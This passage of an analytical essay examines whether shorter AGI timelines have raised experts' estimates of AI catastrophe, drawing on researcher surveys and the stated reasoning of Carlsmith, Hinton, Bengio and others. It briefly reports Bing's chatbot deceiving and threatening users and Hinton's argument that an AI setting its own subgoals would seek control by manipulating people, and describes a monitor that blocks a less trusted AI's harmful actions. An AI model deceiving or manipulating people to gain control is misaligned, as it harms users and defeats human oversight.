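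Most of that small improvement would come if METR found nothing, because the worried group would then lower its risk estimates slightly. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Questions about ordinary progress were less useful. Learning whether AI had sped up American economic growth by 2030 would not change the estimate of the median person in either group.

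A single answer can't bring people much closer to agreement if they interpret it differently. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so a run of early successes for AI could matter more than any one of these results suggests.

### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The table gives the average answers to this and another statement, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement:

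| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers disagreed that AGI is too far away to worry about and that others exaggerate its risks, as one would expect if people worry more when they think AGI is close. But there were only about ten of them, most from one fellowship programme. People in industry did not fit this pattern, as they were less inclined than academics to dismiss AGI as too far away but more inclined to think that others exaggerate the risks.

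Whether someone agrees that AGI is too far away to worry about doesn't show when they expect it. Two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could answer differently because only one of them thinks 25 years is plenty of time. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

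Field found a strong link between views on risk and "timelines", but "timelines" here meant when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it. People who wanted it soon tended to be less worried, which doesn't show whether expecting it soon makes people more worried.

The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts and then rated the statements again. One text came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AGI arriving soon. None of the texts changed the ratings by more than chance could explain. But only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading may not have changed when anyone expected AGI.

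### Why comparing people can mislead

People with different AGI timelines may report different levels of risk mostly for reasons other than their timelines. Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2035 and puts the risk at 40%, while Ben expects it in 2060 and puts the risk at 5%. Ana might say that her estimate would fall only to 35% if AGI came in 2060, and Ben that his would rise only to 7% if it came in 2035. The difference in dates would then explain at most 5 of the 35 points between them.

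A survey can also miss a real effect of timelines on risk estimates. Suppose that expecting AGI a decade sooner would raise everyone's estimate by ten percentage points, but that their starting points range from almost zero to 90% for reasons unrelated to timelines. A survey of a few dozen of these people could easily find no correlation.

People's starting points differ for many reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make anyone expect AGI later and see less risk. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that personality may play a part, because the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines.

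Friends and colleagues also influence these beliefs. The sceptics said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether other superforecasters had changed their minds, and the worried group said the same about leading alignment researchers. Someone who joins a group that expects AGI soon and fears it may adopt both views at once. Worry could also shorten timelines, if people who fear AI follow its progress more closely and then expect AGI sooner.

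If these characteristics stay the same while a person's expected date for AGI changes, they can't explain a change in that person's risk estimate. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the eight weeks, soon after GPT-4 came out, and nobody in that group raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

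It's more useful to ask one person how their answer would change. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant, whom they call Xander, who considered what it would mean if METR found the dangerous abilities by 2030. Xander started from 35% and added ten points "for shorter timelines". Others in the same group thought the finding would make them less worried, because it would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch the danger.

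## Did risk estimates rise when expected dates moved?

Surveying similar groups of people with the same questions several years apart avoids some of the problems of comparing one person with another. If shorter timelines raise risk estimates, those estimates should rise after the expected dates move closer and fall if the dates move later again.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has published three surveys of people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same each time. The last three columns give the probability that people put on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that HLMI will exist:

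| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Median risk | Mean risk | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | over 300 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. The median risk didn't move, and the mean went down.

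In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences the year before. In 2023 it added four more venues and offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of the people it reached responded. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain the earlier dates, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original conferences and the new venues had similar opinions. But each survey used a fresh sample, so these figures don't track how any individual's views changed.

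Each respondent to the HLMI question gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within certain numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls.

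The question's format also matters a lot. In 2023, respondents who named a number of years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys. The shift is probably still real, since even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The expected date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It moved much more between August 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. As a group, these researchers shortened their timelines later than Cotra, who had already moved from about 2050 to 2040 by the summer of 2022.

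### What the risk question can detect

Respondents estimated outcomes on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so their answers measure conditional risk and can't show a deadline effect. The flat median is therefore not evidence against such an effect.

A preparation effect could show up in the survey if it was large enough. McAleese guesses that the risk falls by one percentage point for each year AGI is delayed, so moving its arrival from 2060 to 2047 would roughly double the risk, from 12% to 25%. If the researchers had expected the risk to fall that fast and nothing else had changed, their median should have risen from 5% to about 10%, and their mean from 14% to almost 30%. Lifland has the risk falling more slowly, so an arrival 13 years earlier would raise it by only about a fifteenth of its value. The median would rise from 5% to 5.3%, a change too small to notice in a survey where most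 people give round numbers.

The researchers also answered questions that mention extinction directly, and their answers changed just as little. The mean probability they gave that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. For the same outcome resulting from an inability to control AI, the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%, respectively.

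Only 149 people answered the first of these questions in 2022, and their answers varied widely. Allowing for chance, the true mean could have fallen by up to about three points or risen by up to about four. A rise of one point, roughly what Lifland's slope implies, could easily go undetected.

Neither question had a deadline. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years only in 2023, so there are no results from other years to compare. Any deadline effect on that question would probably be small, because its mean answer was less than two percentage points below the mean for the question with no time limit.

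### Why the estimates may not have risen

The simplest explanation is that most machine learning researchers don't think extra time would make AI much safer. In 2023 a majority rated Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, as very important or among the most important problems in the field. But researchers generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Those who see no hurry to start on the problem have little reason to worry about having 13 fewer years to solve it.

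They may also have had reasons to become less worried that happened to arise at the same time. Governments started to discuss regulation in 2023, and two widely signed letters drew attention to the dangers. Some of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project lowered their estimates that spring for reasons like these. ChatGPT might also have reassured people by showing that a language model could follow ordinary instructions. If these developments lowered conditional risk for every arrival date, they could have hidden a preparation effect.

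That would also help explain why the share of respondents giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell by ten percentage points, too large a drop to put down to chance. But respondents also gave less probability on average to extremely good outcomes, so part of the change was a shift towards the middle of the range. Answers to the direct questions about extinction also show no clear fall. These results are therefore weak evidence that researchers in the field became less worried about AI in 2023.

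A third possibility is that the new date for HLMI didn't mean much to the people who gave it. For the very similar milestone of automating every occupation, respondents gave 2116, which was 48 years earlier than the date given in 2022 but still 93 years away. On McAleese's guess, the risk reaches zero in 2072, so moving an arrival from 2164 to 2116 would add no risk.

Expectations for nearer milestones barely changed either. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Respondents also didn't start to expect a more sudden takeoff. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. So the surveys don't suggest that researchers connected an earlier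 arrival with a faster and more dangerous one.

### Worry rose while the dates stood still

The surveys show some signs of growing concern, but most of it came before the dates moved. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%. Over those six years, the expected date for HLMI moved by only one year, and the date for full automation of occupations shifted later by 28 years.

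Then the expected dates moved much earlier, but the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose only slightly, to 70%. If earlier dates were the main cause of concern, that share would probably have risen more in the second period than in the first. Wanting more safety research isn't the same as giving a high probability of catastrophe. Still, shorter timelines probably weren't what changed these researchers' minds about safety between 2016 and 2022.

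The 5% figure may also be less stable than it looks. Grace and colleagues cite a separate 2019 survey in which 524 researchers from the same two conferences gave a median of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. The median more than doubled between that survey and 2022, but it was the same in 2022 as in 2016. Because different teams ran the 2019 and 2022 surveys, the three-point difference between them is weak evidence of a trend.

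### The surveys stop too early

The last published survey results are from October 2023, and timelines have shortened since then. The median AGI date on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Surveying the same researchers today would be a much stronger test of whether risk estimates rise when timelines shorten.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". In January 2026, the newest survey post on the AI Impacts blog was still a set of answers to questions about methods.

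Other surveys can't fill the gap, because their respondents or questions were different. Among the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 38% gave a chance of 10% or more. But Epoch AI describes the forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community, so they may well have already been more worried than the average machine learning researcher in 2023.

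Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The difference could mean that researchers have become more worried, or that they see about the same risk but think it is now close enough to do something about.

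### AI safety researchers in 2021 and 2026

People who work on AI safety have shortened their timelines by more than machine learning researchers had by 2023, so a preparation effect should be easier to see among them. But nobody has repeated a survey of this group, and the best available comparison is between two quite different surveys.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about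 30% and 40%.

The AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 summit survey gave a median risk estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%, which are in the middle of Bensinger's figures. Their median date for AGI was 2033.

Few similar people published dates in 2021, but those who did gave much later ones. Cotra's median at the time was about 2050, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave a median of 2060 that year. If these were typical, expected arrival moved 17 to 27 years closer while the risk estimates hardly changed. Some of the people Bensinger surveyed probably had shorter timelines than these medians, since Kokotajlo and others already expected AGI soon.

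Lifland's and McAleese's guesses imply three to ten percentage points of extra conditional risk per decade, so a move of 17 to 27 years should add between five and 27 points. Adding that to Bensinger's medians would give a range of 25% to 57%. The 2026 median was 25%, at the bottom of this range.

But the result depends on which 2021 survey you start with. Clarke and colleagues' 2021 survey, which went to many of the same organizations, had a median of 10% for the risk at any time. From that starting point, the same calculation gives 15% to 37%, and the 2026 figure of 25% is well within that range. So the 2026 figure can look like either no change or an increase of two and a half times.

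The difference between the two 2021 surveys is surprising, because Clarke and colleagues also counted catastrophes from the misuse of AI, which should have made their figure higher. One reason may be that, among respondents who named their employer, MIRI staff made up about 19% of Bensinger's sample and only 2% of Clarke's. MIRI staff were far more pessimistic than the other respondents, with a median of 70% on Bensinger's second question. But leaving out both them and the people who named no employer only lowers the median to 26%, so MIRI can't be the whole explanation. Bensinger thought some people might also have been influenced by knowing who was asking, or by his online debate about the risk just before the survey.

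The wording makes the comparison with 2026 even harder. The summit survey asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but a future could be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been without either happening. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that the phrase could describe a future far better than the present, if it could have been better still. This would make the 2021 figures too high for a fair comparison and might hide a real increase since then. But neither of Bensinger's questions covered every kind of AI catastrophe. The second left out cases where AI did just what a malicious user wanted, which would make the 2021 figures too low.

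The time limits also differ, but this probably matters less. Bensinger set none, and the summit survey's limit of 2100 would exclude little of the risk for people who all expected AGI by 2045.

The two groups also had different jobs. Bensinger wrote to researchers, and the summit invited leaders, who may have been chosen partly for being good at running organizations. The field also grew a lot in between, and many of the newcomers may have joined because they had started to expect AGI soon. If the newcomers were less pessimistic than those there in 2021, the median could have stayed level even if most of the original group had become more worried.

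Given these surveys, it is hard to argue that the typical estimate among AI safety researchers rose by 20 or 30 points between 2021 and 2026, unless the people who answered in 2021 were unusually pessimistic or interpreted the question very broadly. The surveys don't settle whether researchers became more worried over that period.

### Forecasters who moved their dates both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small group that Kokotajlo leads, could provide a better test because it publishes frequent updates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing it.

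The project's forecasts then moved to later dates during 2025. In response to news stories about this, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out their past estimates, which had shifted gradually, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

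Three months later, the expected dates had moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's timelines slightly again.

If the arrival date drives these forecasters' risk estimates, the estimates should have fallen a little in 2025 and risen a little in 2026. A forecaster whose estimate rises whenever AGI looks closer, but doesn't fall when AGI looks further away, is probably responding to something other than the date. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are good people to ask about this, because their proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 suggests they think a later arrival would be safer.

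Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland seems to have published risk estimates from before and after these changes, so the test has no result yet. Even if they had, the effect might be too small to see. Kokotajlo's median moved about 18 months closer in early 2026. At three to ten points per decade, that would add about 0.5 to 1.5 points to the conditional risk. People who think catastrophe is quite likely usually round their estimates to the nearest five or ten points, so even if Kokotajlo believed in the steeper slope, he could have no reason to change the number he quotes.

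An estimate with a short deadline would change much more, but most of the change would be a deadline effect, which isn't evidence of whether the forecaster thought the lost preparation time mattered.

Some of the reasons for the 2026 revision would be well suited to testing the preparation effect. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists the project's switch to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements as one reason. A better measurement of how fast AI is improving can bring the expected date closer without showing anything new about whether AI systems are safe. If a forecaster's conditional risk rose after such a change, lost preparation time would be a much more likely reason than if it rose after the release of an alarming new model.

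## What reasons did people give for raising their estimates?

Surveys show whether a group's estimates moved, but not why. For that we have to go to individuals, and several well-known ones have explained in public what changed their minds about AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. The table sets out what five people said about dates and risk:

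| Person | Dates | Risk | Did they give earlier dates as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% chance of dangerous systems by 2070 | 5% by 2070, then over 10% | No |
| Soares | 85% chance of the same systems by 2070 | Over 77% by 2070 | No |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more away, later 10 years or less | About 10% in 2023, later 10 to 20% | One of several |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries away, then 5 to 20 years | No figure, but far more worried in 2023 | One of several |
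| Kokotajlo | Short by 2021, a few years shorter in 2022 | Below 50% if he had Cotra's dates | Yes, but not for a rise |

### Carlsmith's correction

Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled within about a year, and his explanation is the most exact of the five. Soon after publishing the 5% figure, he noticed that it implied humanity had about a 92% chance of being fine if the dangerous systems arrived by 2070, since he had put the chance of their arrival at 65%. In his 2023 essay, he describes imagining himself face to face with perhaps billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expecting to be "more than 8% scared".

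He asks himself whether he saw enough worrying evidence that year to justify doubling his estimate, and answers that he may have, but that he may also just have been wrong in 2021. He doesn't mention a discovery about alignment or say that he had come to expect the systems sooner, and earlier dates alone couldn't have taken him past 10%.

Much of the shift in Cotra's dates also came from correcting an old mistake, but hers was about a trend that other people could measure, while Carlsmith's was about his own beliefs. His revision is therefore poor evidence that AI became more dangerous between 2021 and 2022. It suggests that some low estimates from that period were lower than their authors' own beliefs supported.

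### Two people who were already worried

Kokotajlo comes closest to naming timelines as the cause. He commented on elifland's 2022 thread that his overall estimate would be below 50% if he held Cotra's timelines. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he had put the risk by 2070 at 65%, so the difference in timelines might account for 15 points or more. This comparison is rough because the two figures have different deadlines and may not cover quite the same kind of AI. Holding Cotra's timelines would also mean believing that AGI is harder to build, which would separately make him less worried.

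Kokotajlo was not describing a rise, either. Another commenter recalled that about a year earlier he had already put the chance of AGI before 2030 at roughly 50%, and Kokotajlo replied that his timeline had since shortened by just a few years. His remark helps explain why he was more worried than Cotra, but it is much less useful for judging whether his own worry had grown.

Soares's reasons have little to do with when AGI will arrive. He thinks alignment depends on theory that people can only develop slowly and in order, and his review of Carlsmith's report predicted that civilization would respond badly even to clear warnings. If he became certain that the dangerous systems would arrive by 2070, his overall estimate could rise only from 77% to a little over 90%, and having less time to prepare could add very little to that.

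Soares thinks time matters, and in his toy model losing two years is fatal. But extra years help only if people use them, so someone who expects people to waste them will put the risk very high whether AGI arrives early or late. Yudkowsky had been giving similar warnings for years before GPT-3. Estimates like theirs raise the average in any survey that includes them, but they were high for reasons that had little to do with shorter timelines.

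### Hinton's dates moved more than his number

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, then added, "Obviously, I no longer think that" (quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* attributes the change to the new language models, especially GPT-4. Hinton compared them with the models of five years earlier and projected the difference forward.

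Hinton also said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports the argument Hinton made at a conference that week. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but GPT-4 seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain. He also argued that developers can run many copies of a model and share what one learns with the others at once, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly to everyone else.

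Hinton then described how such a system could become dangerous. If people let an AI set its own subgoals, it would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. It could get that control by manipulating people, without needing to act on the world directly. He didn't expect companies or countries to stop developing AI, because they compete with one another. These concerns apply as much to an AGI that arrives in 2060 as to one that arrives in 2030.

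Hinton has continued to shorten his timeline. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) covered his September 2026 BBC interview in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). Hinton said that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. When the presenter cited a warning that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, he called 10% a fairly reasonable figure but insisted that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

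Hinton's risk estimate has changed much less than his timeline. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he first put the risk at about 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later. In October 2026 he put it at 10 to 20% over the next few decades. If we take that range and his 2026 estimate of 10% for the next ten years literally, at least half of the danger he sees falls within those ten years. When he thought the danger was 30 years off, his ten-year estimate would presumably have been close to zero. So the shorter timeline could have raised his ten-year estimate from almost nothing to 10% and left his longer-term estimate about the same.

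When Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the risk estimates weren't based on science or research, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of turning over. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026), he also describes the experts as guessing at the odds. Someone who picks a number to show that a danger is serious has no reason to change it when AGI timelines change.

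His argument has stayed the same while his predicted dates have changed. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him warning again that AI could derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends harm. Earlier dates seem to have affected how urgently he campaigns more than how likely he thinks disaster is. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

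### What a distant date had allowed Bengio to ignore

Bengio gave dates more weight than Hinton did. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was then clearly better at reasoning, although its basic design had probably not changed. He had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By August 2023, he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, as he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

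The longer timelines had supported three comforting beliefs: that society would enjoy large benefits from AI long before it became dangerous, that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anyone, and that human-level AI would probably work so differently from current methods that there was little point in designing safety measures for it yet. All three are much harder to believe if human-level AI may be five years away and may resemble GPT-4.

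For more than a decade, Bengio had known the arguments about losing control of AI. In 2019 he read and commented on a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and he understood its reasoning but still thought AI research was on a good course. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that in those years he had been "hiding behind" the belief that the danger was far in the future.

The new dates took away Bengio's excuse for not thinking about conditional risk, a change that neither the deadline effect nor the preparation effect describes. Once he did think about it, he could become more worried by arguments that had been available all along, much as Carlsmith did when he looked again at his 92%. Shorter timelines would still be a cause of the rise in a case like this, but the rise wouldn't reverse if timelines got longer again, because the person can't go back to not having thought about the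 risk.

His account also shows a preparation effect. When he read more about AI safety in 2023, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That had been equally true in 2019. Researchers will probably fill this gap if AGI is a century away, but they may not if it is five years away.

His other reasons did not depend on when AGI would arrive. He realized that people could make a harmless model dangerous through prompting or a little extra training, at almost no cost. Programs such as AutoGPT had shown that people could also turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He also shared Hinton's point about copies: people speak at about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so AI that reached human level would soon be well beyond it.

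### Worry that fell while dates stayed short

By January 2026, Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, according to Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. Three years earlier he had felt desperate, because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He said that the ability of AI systems to act as agents had grown exponentially, as he had expected, and did not say that he now expected powerful AI later.

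Bengio's reason was technical. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing what he calls Scientist AI. Developers now train models to predict what a person would write and then to produce answers that people like, and both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended. Bengio would instead train a model to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Like a weather model, it would predict outcomes without trying to bring any of them about. Developers could first use it as a guard that estimates how likely a less trustworthy AI's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. Later they could build an agent from it by having it estimate which actions would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

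In the April interview, Bengio said that about eight months of mathematical work had made him more confident. He believed he had found conditions under which such an AI would almost never do harm of its own accord. Listeners doubted that it could compete with AI trained directly to act, and one thought everyone would still die. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-sized model would cost billions. Bengio hopes to finish "in a reasonable number of years", before other systems become too powerful, so his optimism depends on how much time is left.

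His total estimate may have fallen less than his remarks to Goldman suggest, because the mathematics doesn't cover people who use AI to do harm. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was now probably a greater danger than losing control of AI, partly because he could see a way to keep control. A permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe.

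Growing alarm about AI can make people more optimistic. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio says he becomes more optimistic that countries will cooperate as evidence of the danger builds up. A commenter on the blog post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* had moved their median date for AGI from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, but had slightly lowered their estimate of doom because other people were "finally freaking out". By Lifland's and McAleese's guesses, AGI arriving 15 to 20 years earlier should have raised that estimate by five to 20 percentage points. If the commenter agreed, the public's reaction must have lowered it by at least as much.

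### One model, several conclusions

By the middle of 2023 Hinton and Bengio had both changed their minds about dates and danger, largely because of the same few models. Those models could have changed the two beliefs separately. Carlsmith's essay lists many of the things that struck him in early 2023, and they bear on dates and conditional risk in different ways:

| What people saw | What it suggests about dates | What it suggests about conditional risk |
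|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was much better than earlier models | AGI is closer | Developers can build abilities they don't understand |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot deceived and threatened people | Very little | AI is harder to steer than people hoped |
| Google declared a "Code Red" and Microsoft announced a race | AGI may be closer, because companies will spend more | Companies will be less willing to wait |
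| People quickly turned chatbots into agents | AGI may be a little closer | Someone will try the risky thing as soon as it is possible |
| Experts and the public took the warnings seriously | AGI may come later, if governments act | Developers and governments may take more care |

Only the reasons in the second column can produce a deadline effect or a preparation effect. We can sort a person's reasons by asking whether each would still have worried them if they had been certain, both before and after raising their estimate, that AGI would arrive in 2045. Hinton's point about copies sharing knowledge clearly would, and so would the Bing chatbot's threats and the race between companies. Bengio's worry that nobody knows how to control an AI agent would be much weaker, since researchers would have had 22 years to find out.

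People could see the evidence without becoming more worried. Goldman notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. All three had seen the same models. People's conclusions depended on what they already thought about intelligence and about whether a system that learns from text can be steered.

Common causes don't account for everything, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected written explanations from forecasters. Optimists and pessimists agreed on the preparation effect, that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. But they agreed only about its direction. Some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of the world's population, the institute's threshold for a catastrophe.

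### Evidence people should have counted already

It is somewhat odd to become much more worried because of GPT-4 if you had expected something like it. Carlsmith knew about the scaling results and had no particular reason to expect the trends to change. He says that the new models surprised him at a gut level, though they were not very surprising given his explicit beliefs.

He uses an invented example to show what goes wrong. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the risk of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be:

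80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

One reason for raising an estimate before GPT-6 comes out is that someone who already thinks it will probably be frightening should already be worried. If their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 42%, it should rise by only eight points, to 50%, if GPT-6 does turn out to be frighteningly smart.

Now suppose you can't really imagine in advance how a scary smart GPT-6 would feel. You reason that it would mean a shorter timeline and so a somewhat higher risk, and you guess 20% instead of 50%. Your estimate today is then 80% × 20% + 20% × 10%, or 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and you interact with it, your estimate jumps to 50%.

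That is a rise of 32 points. By your earlier reasoning, the model's arrival justified only two of them, from 18% to 20%. The other 30 come from having misjudged how you would react. An outside observer would see a startling new model, a shorter timeline and a much higher estimate of doom, and might well conclude that the shorter timeline had caused the rise.

The mistake can also cost you money. Suppose you agree today that if GPT-6 is scary smart, you will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. You expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then, so this looks like a profit of $10. When the time comes you think it is worth $50, and you have to hand it over for $30. (Carlsmith leaves aside how the buyer would collect.)

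The same reasoning applies to people who were waiting for a particular sign. Carlsmith mentions people who said they would keep their estimate below 1% until the experts were worried. Suppose one of them thought in 2021 that there was a 40% chance that leading researchers such as Hinton and Bengio would publicly warn of the danger, and would have raised their estimate to 5% if that happened. Their estimate should already have been at least 2%. Their later rise to 5% would look like a response to the news of 2023, but they should have made part of that increase in 2021.

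An estimate made in fear may not be the right one. Someone with a phobia of flying will give a much higher chance of a crash once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith still trusts his future self more about AI, because his future self will have seen more. He is willing to apply this in both directions, so if he one day meets an AGI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will take that as evidence that he was too worried before. People do sometimes react less than they expected, since it is hard to feel that something from science fiction has arrived when their surroundings are the same as usual.

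### When a steady rise is reasonable

Some people can expect to become gradually more worried without making a mistake. The boat on the river with the missing sign is one example. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes another, which has more to do with preparation.

Suppose AGI will certainly arrive in ten years and will cause a catastrophe unless someone has solved alignment by then. Each year there is a 7% chance that someone does. The risk of catastrophe is the chance that all ten years pass without a solution, which is 0.93^10, or about 48%. It rises to 52% after one year without a solution and to 70% after five. You can predict these rises, but you can't add them to your estimate in advance, because each year there is also a small chance of a solution, which would reduce the estimate to zero.

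The forecaster in this example never changes the expected date of AGI, so the estimate rises only because time runs out. If they instead decided in the first year that AGI was five years away, not ten, their estimate would go straight from 48% to 70%. Shortening the timeline by five years has the same effect here as five years passing without progress in alignment. Part of the rise in risk estimates since 2020 could therefore have happened even among people who didn't change their expected date, if they had been counting on progress in alignment that didn't come.

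A steady rise can also mean that someone is counting the same evidence more than once. One commenter on the post imagines hearing one person after another announce a new belief, all because of the same piece of evidence. Suppose you put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, which is odds of one to nine, and the evidence justifies doubling those odds. Your estimate should rise to 18%. If you hear three such announcements and double the odds each time, you reach 47%. A person in this position should lower their estimate rather than keep raising it. Anyone who followed the resignations, interviews and open letters of 2023 could have made this mistake, since many of the people behind them were reacting to the same few models.

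### How far to trust the explanations

People often don't know why they changed their minds. The commenter whose date moved from about 2050 to the early 2030s first attributed the change to progress in language models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had kept improving on a trend that the commenter had thought 30% likely to stop, and Google's Minerva had shown that getting a language model to do mathematics wasn't very hard. The commenter later added that the change had mainly come from luck and curiosity, which led them to join a reading group in 2019, where they picked up the views of the people around them.

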